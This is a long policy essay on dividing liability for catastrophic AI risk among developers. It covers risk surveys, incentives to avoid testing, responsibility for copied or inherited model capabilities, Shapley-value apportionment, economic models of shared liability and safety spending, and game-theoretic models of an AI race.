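A developer has a reason to understate its own risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent. Developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. Trout would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

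These protections would work less well if the survey were used to divide a fixed total, as in market-share liability. A developer could then directly reduce its own payment by exaggerating its rivals' risks. If A persuaded the experts that B's yearly risk was 0.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent, A's share would fall from 20 to about 17 percent, saving it $33 billion in a $1 trillion catastrophe. Ignoring A's answers about itself would not prevent this.

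Finding independent experts may be difficult. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading outside testing organizations and make up much of their staff. Many of these former employees probably still own shares in the developers. The organizations also need the developers' permission to test their models.

The choice of survey question matters as much as whether respondents answer honestly. One of Trout's example questions is how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a disaster. That question yields the same estimate for two models trained with equal compute, even if their safeguards differ. To distinguish between them, the survey would have to describe each developer's models and how it releases them, and experts would need access to information that developers now keep private. Trout sees an advantage in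 surveys here, because a developer's staff can report how worried they are without revealing the security-sensitive reasons.

The method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but they may all share the same mistaken belief about an event that has never happened. Trout says the available studies agree with the theory but that the method needs more testing.

### The incentive not to know

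Better estimates of risk require developers to study their own models. They have reason not to, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them and bad news can damage their reputations. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can force them to test their products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because no comparable regulator exists and the developers employ most of the people who could discover the risks.

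Charging developers by estimated risk could make this even worse. Suppose outsiders know little about C and assume its yearly risk is 0.2 percent, the same as A's, which makes C's share 40 percent. If C runs a thorough study, finds that the true figure is 0.7 percent and publishes it, its share rises to 70 percent. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, the study would cost C an extra $300 billion. C could avoid this by using the results to make its model safer, but it can't be sure in advance that it will find a way. Compute and revenue rules don't have this drawback, because test results don't affect what a developer owes under them.

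One remedy would be to presume a high risk for developers that don't test. Washington's DES rule similarly made companies that couldn't prove their market share cover the rest of the damages. If an untested C were presumed to have a risk of 1 percent, its share would be 77 percent, and publishing the study would save it money. The presumed risk would have to be high enough that most developers expected testing to reduce their share, and outsiders would have to check that the tests were thorough.

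Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that legislatures could consider. A developer that loses a lawsuit might owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors might be personally liable for not having hired them. Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check the work.

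## Dividing responsibility for published, copied and inherited capabilities

Each of these measures assigns a model to one company, but several companies may have contributed to what the model can do. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor had built it by further training Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights were published by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Part of the training method came from research by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. A month earlier, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of secretly training its models on answers from Anthropic's model Claude. If criminals used a model with this history to shut down a power grid, a court might have to consider four companies, only one of which released the model they used.

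### Successor models

Inherited weights are the easiest contribution to trace, because the successor begins as an exact copy of the older model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained Kimi K2.5 on more text, mostly code, then had it attempt programming tasks and rewarded good solutions. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, described Cursor's access as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026).

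Cursor ran both models on the same tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Kimi's score as a share of Composer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 59% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 77% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 88% |

Moonshot's figure for Kimi on the last test is 73.0, which would raise the share to 99 percent. So the inherited share of Composer 2's ability could be anywhere from 59 to 99 percent, depending on the test and who ran it. The low figure comes from a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work, which is the kind of work it trained Composer 2 to do. None of the three tests measures how much either model would help someone cause a catastrophe.

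### Published research

DeepSeek published a training method called GRPO, in which a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the others. Cursor used a modified version, dropping an adjustment that biased the length of the model's answers. Methods are published for others to use, so nobody disputes that Cursor was free to do this. But Cursor compared Composer 2 with its base model, not with a version trained by some other method, so there isn't even a rough figure for how much DeepSeek's research added.

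Ideas also spread when a company publishes little. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several developers had their own versions within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses went into o1. Epoch AI suggests that developers may put more effort into a problem once a rival has shown it can be solved. A court would probably struggle to put a number on that kind of help.

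### Distillation

A developer can also train its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they were aimed at skills such as coding and using software tools. It did not say which of Moonshot's Kimi models had benefited.

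More accusations followed in September, when three US agencies named six Chinese companies, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI also made its own complaint about Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, dismissed a similar charge against Alibaba as "technological hegemony anxiety" and said distillation is common throughout the industry. The state-run *Global Times* published his remarks in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

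The clearest measurements of distillation come from a case where the source developer cooperated. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of difficult science questions. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold.

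We can't tell from that how much Moonshot gained from Claude, and informed people disagree. Anthropic, which supports export controls and thinks distillation undermines them, says that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks distillation is useful but far from the main driver of their progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that copied answers can give a model a start in a new subject, but that most of the work remains after that. Lambert also expects the benefit to keep shrinking as developers rely more on training by trial and error.

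*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the government to act against the practice, explains why it is hard to settle the dispute over how much a model gains from copied answers. Measuring the gain directly would require training the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. Analysts have neither the original model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

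Even an exact figure for how much capability was copied would not give a share of the risk, because risk also depends on safeguards. Anthropic says copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A White House memo described in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* makes the same point, but adds that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities.

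### Allowed and forbidden copying

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, distinguishes authorized distillation from adversarial distillation. CNAS uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for unauthorized copying that serves a foreign adversary. For liability, the copier's nationality matters less than whether the original developer agreed to the copying and what it did to prevent it. Moonshot published its weights and congratulated Cursor on using them, and OpenAI sells some customers tools for distilling its models. But Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it tries to detect and block the accounts that copiers use.

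One developer in a chain of copying may also have permission when another does not. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines lawfully used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its model Inkling. If Kimi had learned some of its skills from Claude, Thinking Machines would have lawfully acquired skills that Moonshot had taken without permission.

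Existing law roughly indicates which sources a court could hold liable. American courts generally hold the supplier of a component liable only if the component was itself defective or the supplier took a substantial part in designing the finished product. Foreseeable criminal misuse doesn't automatically clear the supplier. Under these rules, Moonshot might be liable for weights that were unreasonably dangerous when it published them. DeepSeek is less likely to be liable for its paper, which is hardly a component. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would go further for successor models by covering the developer of any earlier model on which the dangerous one was based.

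### The Shapley value

Even if a court could measure all these contributions, it could not simply charge each company for the risk that would disappear without it, because those amounts can add up to more than the total risk. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, solves this problem. Each contributor's share is the average risk it adds when the contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

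To use different figures from the earlier example, suppose developers A and B would each create a yearly risk of 0.1 percent alone, but together they create 0.5 percent. If A joins first, it adds 0.1 and B adds 0.4. If B joins first, the figures are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, each developer adds 0.25 percent, so their shares add up to the full 0.5. If the court had instead charged each for the risk that would disappear without it, each would owe for 0.4 percent, or 0.8 in total.

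With *n* contributors, the share of contributor *i* is

share of *i* = Σ [ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, *s* is the number of members in the group, and *v* is the risk the group would create by itself.

The Shapley value also handles contributions that duplicate each other. Suppose two laboratories independently publish the same dangerous method, and a third company reads both papers and builds a model with a yearly risk of 0.3 percent. Either paper would have been enough, so neither laboratory passes the but-for test. The Shapley value assigns 0.05 percent to each laboratory and 0.2 percent to the company. Ferey and Dehez's *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* applies it to legal cases of this type, including the two fires in *Kingston*.

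Lawyers may find the result more familiar than the formula. The American Law Institute's summary of tort law describes a two-step method that first separates the harm each defendant caused alone, then divides the rest by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* argues that the mathematics supports this method. In the example, A and B are each responsible for their own 0.1 percent, and the remaining 0.3 percent exists only because their work was combined. The basic Shapley value splits that remainder equally.

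A court could also split it unequally. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) shows that weighted versions can account for misconduct as well as causation. If B had copied A's model by fraud, the court might give B four times A's weight. A would then answer for 0.16 percent and B for 0.34 percent. With a weight of zero, A would answer only for the 0.1 percent it would have created anyway. The fact that A had forbidden the copying would be a natural reason to lower its weight.

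*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues that the Shapley value is the best way to divide compensation among companies that fixed prices together. The numbers it requires would be harder to find for AI. Economists can use sales and prices to estimate how a cartel would have fared without one of its members. For AI, they would have to estimate the danger of models that nobody built. The Shapley value requires an estimate for every possible group of contributors, and four contributors can form 15 groups, while ten can form 1,023.

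Moonshot's share of responsibility for Composer 2 depends heavily on these imagined cases. This example uses CursorBench scores as a stand-in for risk and considers only Moonshot and Cursor. Kimi K2.5 alone scores 36.0, and the two companies' work together scores 61.3. If Cursor's training would have been worth nothing without Kimi, Moonshot's share is 79 percent. But Cursor chose Kimi after comparing several possible base models, and if it could have reached a score of 50 with another one, Moonshot's share falls to 39 percent. Moonshot would be making the substitution argument again, this time as a supplier. The argument would fail under the test that looks only at what actually happened, because Cursor did use Kimi.

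### Which companies to charge

Suppose B builds on A's published model and releases the result, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. With a combined risk of 0.5 percent a year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. Suppose also that when A published, it could reasonably have foreseen a combined risk of only 0.3 percent. One way to charge A for its foreseeable contribution is to repeat the Shapley calculation with the lower figure and charge B the rest of the $5 billion.

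| Rule | A's expected yearly cost | B's expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Charge only the last developer | $0 | $5 billion |
| Shapley value | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| A's foreseeable contribution | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

Charging only the last developer is by far the simplest rule, because nobody has to work out where the model's abilities came from. B also chose to release the model and could have added safeguards. But under this rule A has no financial reason to make its own model harder to misuse. If A could lower the combined risk to 0.3 percent, it would prevent $2 billion of expected harm a year but save nothing, whereas under the Shapley value it would save $1 billion. And if a court decided that B should pay only for the 0.4 percent it added, nobody would pay for the remaining $1 billion.

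The rule would also be easy to exploit. A large developer could publish a powerful base model and leave the last, most dangerous stage of training to a small company with no assets.

Charging every source, by contrast, would discourage publication. If DeepSeek owed money whenever a model trained with GRPO did harm, it would have good reason to stop publishing its methods. Safety researchers would have the same reason, because a paper on how to get around a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as the developers who repair them. An exemption for "safety research" would be hard to define, since training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and then made chatbots far more useful. Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that developers would slow down if they shared every capability finding immediately. If that is right, less publication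 could speed up the race.

Making developers pay for what others copy from them would encourage better defenses. Anthropic responded to the campaigns partly by tightening checks on educational accounts and security research programs, because copiers often abused them. According to CNAS, many American developers already hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to make copying harder. A developer liable for copying would probably do more of both, but this would make its models harder for independent researchers to study. It still could not stop all copying, since cloud companies that host its models may promise customers not to share their conversations with the developer.

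Foreseeability avoids some of these problems. A company that publishes weights knows that others will train them further, while the inventor of a general training method can predict very little about its uses. But after the accusations of 2026, no leading developer can call distillation unforeseeable. A rule based on foreseeability alone would therefore hold Anthropic liable for copying that it had tried to stop, so a court should also ask whether the source took reasonable precautions. The court would also have to consider what the source should have foreseen, or a developer could reduce its liability by never studying what others might do with its model.

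The evidence best supports charging developers for weights they chose to publish, because the link to later models is documented and further training is predictable. Published papers should probably be exempt, and a developer whose model others copied against its wishes should pay only if it was careless. The last developer in the chain would owe the rest. But even the link through weights may not last long. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. That model will contain none of Moonshot's weights, even if Cursor learned much of what it knows about training by working on Moonshot's Kimi.

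## What economic theory says about shared liability and care

How a court divides liability among the companies it holds liable affects how much each has reason to spend on safety. Economists study this with simplified models of firms that care only about money. We assume for now that developers fit that description, can pay whatever they owe and are not racing one another.

### Fixed shares and risk-based shares

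Let D be the harm a catastrophe would do, and let p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ be each developer's yearly chance of causing one. Under a fixed-share charge, a developer pays a set fraction s of the cost of any catastrophe, whoever caused it. Its expected payment each year is

s × D × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

If the developer lowers its own risk by x, expected harm falls by D × x, but the developer's payment falls by only s × D × x. A developer with a 20 percent share gets a fifth of the benefit of its own safety work, and its competitors get the rest through lower payments.

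Under a risk-based charge, a developer's share is its own risk divided by everyone's risk, so the total cancels out:

[pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)] × D × (p₁ + … + pₙ) = pᵢ × D

The developer now pays only for its own risk. If it lowers that risk by x, it saves D × x, which is all of the harm it prevents.

In the three-developer example, suppose C can halve its yearly risk, from 0.7 to 0.35 percent, by spending $1.5 billion a year. If a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in harm, that spending prevents $3.5 billion of expected harm a year.

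| Rule | C's expected payment before | After | C saves | Does C do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share (20%) | $2 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion | No |
| Revenue share (10%) | $1 billion | $0.65 billion | $0.35 billion | No |
| Risk-based | $7 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | Yes |

Under the compute rule, C's work would save A $1.75 billion and B $1.05 billion. They could therefore afford to pay C to do it, and all three would be better off. But they would have to agree on a price and check that C had done the work.

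Fixed shares also affect who stays in business. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) surveys research on firms that have to pay for harm they couldn't have prevented. Such a firm still has the right incentive to take care, but it may give up a worthwhile activity. For example, a carmaker that had to pay for accidents caused by bad roads might make too few cars. Under the compute rule, A expects to pay $5 billion a year although it causes only $2 billion of expected harm. If A's business is worth $4 billion a year to society and to A, A would close it even though the benefits exceed the harm. C would keep running a business worth $3 billion that causes $7 billion of expected harm, because C pays only $2 billion.

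### When victims can trace some of the harm

In *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, Shavell (1983) proved a more general version of the risk-based result. He assumes that exactly one party causes each accident and that courts can work out the right probabilities. If the court knows who caused the accident, that party pays in full. If not, each party pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the accident.

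Suppose nobody can trace a fraction u of a developer's catastrophes, and let U be the yearly risk of an untraceable catastrophe from all the developers together. The developer's expected payment is

p × (1 − u) × D + U × (p × u / U) × D = p × D

It again pays for exactly the harm it can expect to cause. The payment doesn't depend on u, so a developer gains nothing by being hard to trace. Under the compute rule, C would pay the whole cost of a catastrophe that victims traced to it, but only 20 percent of the cost of one they couldn't trace. C would therefore still have much of the incentive to choose the less traceable form of release, which is what worries Ramakrishnan.

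A court would need to know how often catastrophes can be traced to each developer, as well as how much risk each creates. Suppose victims could trace three quarters of the catastrophes caused by A and B, which keep logs, but only a quarter of those caused by C. C would then account for 87.5 percent of the untraceable risk, although it creates 70 percent of the total risk. A court that charged C for only 70 percent of the untraceable risk would undercharge it by about $1 billion a year.

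Shavell compared proportional liability with the ordinary more-likely-than-not rule. In one example, two firms each have a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and each gains 75 from its business. Each causes 100 of expected harm, so neither should operate. But if half the accidents are untraceable, each firm is only 50 percent likely to have caused any one of those, and neither pays for them under the ordinary rule. Each firm then expects to pay only 50, so both stay in business. The four developers in the epidemic case would avoid paying for the same reason.

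The ordinary rule can also give a firm too much incentive to take care. If nobody could trace a catastrophe to a developer and courts accepted risk estimates as proof, C would pay for every catastrophe, because it creates 70 percent of the risk. Its expected cost would be $10 billion a year. If C cut its risk to just under 0.3 percent, no developer would create more than half the total, and none of the three would pay anything. C would therefore be willing to spend almost $10 billion to prevent about $4 billion of expected harm.

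Shavell favors proportional liability only where uncertainty about the cause is common, as with many environmental and health risks. Proportional liability would probably bring more lawsuits, since a victim could recover something even if the probability that the defendant caused the harm were only 25 percent. Trials would probably cost more too, because the court would have to settle on a precise probability and hear from more defendants.

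The assumption of a single cause fits the epidemic, in which one model helped the attackers, but not harm from a model like Composer 2, which several companies helped to create. The assumption that courts know the probabilities is harder to defend. Shavell treated the DES makers' market shares as approximate probabilities of causation, but AI developers' market shares would be a much poorer guide to those probabilities.

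### When the estimates are wrong

A developer may still have an incentive to do safety work when assessors misjudge its level of risk. Suppose assessors always estimate C's risk at half its true value but notice when it changes. C would pay $5.4 billion a year before the safety work and $2.4 billion afterwards, so it would still do the work to save about $3 billion a year.

If assessors don't notice the improvement, C's share stays at 70 percent, and the risk-based charge works like a fixed one. C still saves $2.45 billion, which is enough in this case. But if A halves its risk, preventing $1 billion of expected harm, and the assessors miss it, A's share stays at 20 percent and it saves only $200 million. Missed improvements weaken the incentive to reduce risk most for developers with small shares of the risk.

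A developer could also save money by gaming the official tests. If C halved its estimated risk that way, its share would fall from 70 to about 54 percent. C would save $1.6 billion a year without preventing any harm, and A and B would pay that money instead.

### When a developer's share grows with its output

Developers can also change their compute and revenue shares by growing or shrinking. Suppose the industry uses 100 units of compute, so that A has 50, B has 30 and C has 20, and each developer's risk grows in step with its compute. Under a compute rule, a developer pays for all its units at the industry's average risk. One more unit raises its expected payment by about

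D × [(1 − s) × the average risk per unit + s × its own risk per unit]

For A, an extra unit adds about $70 million a year to the payment but only $40 million to expected harm. For C, it adds about $150 million to the payment and $350 million to expected harm. The compute rule therefore discourages the safer developer's growth too much and the riskier developer's growth too little. A risk-based charge would add $40 million to A's payment and $350 million to C's, matching the increase in expected harm.

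*Market Share Liability versus (Random) Strict Liability* (Mungan 2024) compares market-share liability with ordinary strict liability. It uses the standard Cournot model of competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and their combined output determines the price. The firms also choose how safe to make their products, which can harm people who aren't customers.

Mungan finds that strict liability gives a firm at least as much reason to be safe as market-share liability does if the proportion of cases in which victims can prove their claim is at least equal to the firm's market share. Under market-share liability, C has a 20 percent compute share and so gets 20 percent of the benefit of its safety work. Strict liability would give C the same 20 percent if victims could prove the source of one in five of C's catastrophes. For A, which has a 50 percent share, they would have to prove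 it half the time.

Mungan finds that a court could do better than using market shares by choosing one firm in the market at random and making it pay for everything. Firms have the same incentive to take care on average, but their liability is less closely tied to their output, so they produce more. With three developers, C would pay a third of the time, and halving its risk would save it $1.17 billion, which is more than under the compute rule but still not enough. A would have less incentive to take care than under the compute rule, because its chance of being chosen is smaller than its market share.

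Mungan prefers strict liability on the assumption that firms aren't already producing too much, which may not be true of AI developers. If victims can rarely prove which model caused a catastrophe, developers pay for little of the harm and may well produce too much. Reducing output could then be an advantage of a liability rule. Mungan suggests correcting overproduction by making the randomly chosen firm pay more than the victims lost.

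Mungan treats the two rules as alternatives, but courts use market shares only when victims can't identify the source. Suppose victims could trace 30 percent of C's catastrophes. Under strict liability alone, the safety work would save C $1.05 billion, which is less than the work costs, so C wouldn't do it. Adding a 20 percent share of liability for the untraceable catastrophes would raise the saving to $1.54 billion, just enough to cover the cost. A fixed share is a weak incentive, but it can still be enough to get the safety work done when victims would otherwise get nothing.

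### Dividing the damages equally

A court could also ignore market shares and charge every firm the same amount. *Imperfect competition, joint harm and market share liability* (Charreire and Langlais, 2017) compares this rule with market-share liability for two competing firms, and *Should environment be a concern for competition policy* (Charreire and Langlais, 2020) extends the analysis to any number of identical firms. In both models, the firms sell the same product and together harm third parties, and nobody can separate their contributions to the harm. Each firm decides how much to produce and how much to spend on safety, and the safety spending doesn't depend on output.

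With n identical firms, each firm gets only 1/n of the benefit of its safety spending, whether damages are divided equally or by market share. Under market shares, a firm that produces more also takes on a larger share of the damages. With five firms, expanding output raises a firm's liability three times as fast as it would under equal division. Firms therefore produce less under market shares, and because they then have less harm to prevent, they also spend less on safety. Charreire and Langlais found that total expected harm could go up or down as a result.

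When more firms enter the market, each gets a smaller fraction of the benefit of its own care. In the larger model, total safety spending falls even though more firms contribute to it. A court could restore the incentive to take care by multiplying damages by the number of firms. If liability is divided equally, this works better as competition increases, and with very many firms the industry approaches the ideal levels of output and care. If liability is divided by market share, the multiplied damages eventually make production so expensive that the industry shrinks toward nothing.

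The multiplier would be awkward for unequal developers. Under the compute rule, a court would have to multiply C's payments by five but only double A's to give each the full benefit of its safety work. Each developer would then expect to pay $10 billion a year, so the industry would pay $30 billion for $10 billion of harm.

Charreire and Langlais also discuss a modified market share, which multiplies each firm's output by its product's chance of causing harm. If the harms from different firms simply add up, each firm pays for exactly the harm it causes, as under the risk-based charge. They don't think a court could use this method for pollution that nobody can divide among its sources. The method may suit AI better if each catastrophe comes from one developer's model, although the court would still need the risk estimates.

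Some of the economic models' other assumptions fit AI reasonably well. For example, they assume that the cost of care doesn't depend on output, and research on making an AI model safe does cost about the same however many people use it. But they also assume that one firm's safety spending makes the whole industry's output less dangerous. That may be true of published safety research, but a filter on C's model doesn't make A's model safer. They also assume that expected harm grows with the square of total output, which describes factories polluting a river better than attackers using a single AI model.

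### When one developer's care affects another's liability

The risk-based charge gives each developer the full benefit of its care because the total risk is the sum of the developers' separate risks. When C halves its risk, A's share rises from 20 to about 31 percent, but expected harm falls from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. A's expected payment stays at $2 billion, so C's decision does not affect A.

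That balance no longer holds when one firm's precautions change how useful another's are. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) gives the example of two manufacturers that each make one component of a product. Each component is defective with probability 2/3, or 1/3 if its maker takes care, and an accident causes harm of 90. The manufacturers are strictly liable and divide the damages in proportion to the probability that each made a defective component.

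Suppose first that an accident happens only if both components are defective. If neither maker takes care, expected harm is 40 (2/3 × 2/3 × 90), and each pays 20. If one takes care, expected harm falls to 20, and that maker pays a third of it, or 6⅔. Its care prevents 20 of harm but saves it only 13⅓, because the careless maker's payment falls too. If care costs 16, one maker should take it, but neither will.

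Now suppose that an accident happens if either component is defective. If neither maker takes care, expected harm is 80, and each pays 40. If one takes care, expected harm falls only to 70, but that maker's payment falls to 23⅓. The maker saves 16⅔ by preventing 10 of harm, because the other 6⅔ of liability shifts to the other maker. If care costs 16, both makers take it and each bears a total cost of 41, compared with 40 if neither had taken care.

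The epidemic case resembles the second example, because attackers refused by one model can try another. Suppose half of the catastrophes that C stops its own model from causing would happen anyway with A's or B's model. C's safety work would then prevent only $1.75 billion of expected harm, but C would still save $3.5 billion under the risk-based charge, and A and B would pay $1.75 billion more. C might therefore spend more on safety work than the work was worth.

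That extra incentive can also be useful. In the second example, suppose care costs each maker 14. If both take care, they prevent 30 of harm at a total cost of 28, so care is worthwhile. If they split the damages equally, a maker saves only 5 by taking care alone and 10 if the other is already careful, so neither would take care. If the damages are divided according to risk, each saves at least 16⅔ by taking care, so both do. When attackers can switch models, a risk-based charge can give a developer a reason to add safeguards even if its competitors haven't.

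Guttel and Leshem would adjust each firm's share of liability according to how the firms' precautions interact. They would have careful firms pay less than their proportional share when it takes two failures to cause harm, and careless firms pay less than theirs when one failure is enough. A court would need to know which situation applied, and the answer could vary by type of attack.

### If only careless developers pay

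The calculations so far assume strict liability. Under negligence, even a fixed share can be a strong incentive. Suppose a court would find C negligent for not doing the $1.5 billion of safety work. Under the compute rule, C would avoid its whole $2 billion payment by doing the work, not just $0.7 billion of it, so it would do the work. Under the revenue rule, C would avoid only $1 billion, so it would not do the work.

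Guttel and Leshem explain why economists usually think the division of damages doesn't affect care under negligence. In their example, two firms can each spend 20 to help prevent a harm of 100. If both were negligent, a court would make the first pay 90 percent and the second 10 percent. The first firm takes care to avoid paying 90. The second would then be the only negligent firm and owe the full 100, so it takes care too. This result depends on the last negligent firm owing all the damages. Under California's market-share rule, the second firm wouldn't spend 20 on care because it would only avoid owing 10.

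Negligence also works this well only if the court requires every precaution worth its cost, and Weil doubts it would. Shavell adds that a firm taking due care doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may expand a business that does more harm than good.

### Evidence from real firms

All these results come from economic models, and no published study seems to have measured whether market-share liability made any company's products safer. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* suggests one reason such an effect would be hard to find. A company that sells in many states may not change its product when only one state changes its law. The same would be true of a state AI law. If a state with a tenth of the victims adopted a risk-based charge and no other state did, C would save only $350 million by halving its risk.

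That study also looked at how increasing drug makers' liability reduced the liability of doctors and others further down the supply chain, which can make them less careful and increase sales of a risky drug. A rule that made AI developers pay more might similarly make the businesses that use their models less careful, if those businesses then owed less.

Companies in a supply chain can also adjust their prices to share the cost. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. The provider may spend too little on safety because the fees it negotiates don't give it the full benefit of that spending. The result is similar when the provider is liable for accidents. The model covers everyday errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but leaves out catastrophes.

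There is better evidence that liability affects innovation. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines a sharp rise in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell considerably, but patenting of the polymers didn't change significantly. Liability on one company can therefore discourage innovation by its customers, as Ben-Shahar's survey would suggest. The study doesn't show whether implants became safer.

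For AI, researchers have so far tested jurors rather than developers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which mock jurors divided fault for harm involving generative AI. It recommends joint and several liability when two or more careless parties cause a harm that can't be divided between them. The results suggest that jurors wouldn't invent fault for a careful business just to get the victim paid. The paper also predicts that this rule would make AI companies invest more in preventing harm, but an experiment on jurors can't test that.

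## What models of an AI race say about liability

A developer in a race can argue that holding back is useless because a rival will build the same thing anyway. If so, its marginal risk (how much its own conduct changes the total probability of catastrophe) is close to zero, and a charge that made it hold back would prevent almost nothing.

The heads of some leading developers describe the race in roughly these terms. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but called such an agreement very hard to enforce (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. By September, AI executives and researchers were asking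 governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### When a rival really would build it anyway

The argument claims both that a developer should build if its rival will and that it should build even if its rival stops. A philosophy teacher separates the two claims in the blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, using a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. If neither does, nothing changes. If one does, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and each side loses D. If there is no catastrophe, the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the probability of catastrophe is still p.

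If the rival builds, a side does better by building too. The danger is the same either way, and joining in gives it an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss. If the rival stops, building pays only when

p < W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the cutoff is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Below it, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each wants to build regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Above it, each side builds only because it expects the other to, and both would stop if each were sure the other would stop too. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

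In this game, the first claim holds at any probability short of certainty, while the second holds only when the risk is low. But the game is set up so that a catastrophe is as likely with one builder as with two, which means one side's restraint makes nobody safer.

### A loss that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, December 2025, revised May 2026) makes the same assumption in a model of when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. The two players could be countries or companies. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower.

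Deploying costs the leader I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a value V, of which the follower gets a fraction S. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player wants to go first once leading pays more than following. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out. The threshold for deployment is therefore

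V = I / [π(1 − 2S)]

D isn't in this formula, so a worse catastrophe doesn't delay anyone.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AGI is 90 percent likely to be safe, the winner takes everything (S = 0), and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. The threshold is then an AGI value of $111 billion. If AGI is worth $150 billion, the leader expects to lose $65 billion and the follower $100 billion, counting the risk of catastrophe, so each player would rather lead.

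A leader that considered only its own expected profit would wait until AGI was worth $222 billion. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

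Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Both would then get zero, which is better than losing $65 billion or $100 billion. They are in a stag hunt, and the cancellation applies only if each is convinced that the other is about to deploy. Tan acknowledges other research in which restraint is stable if the danger is large enough, but argues that it describes the period before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each player takes the other's acceleration as given.

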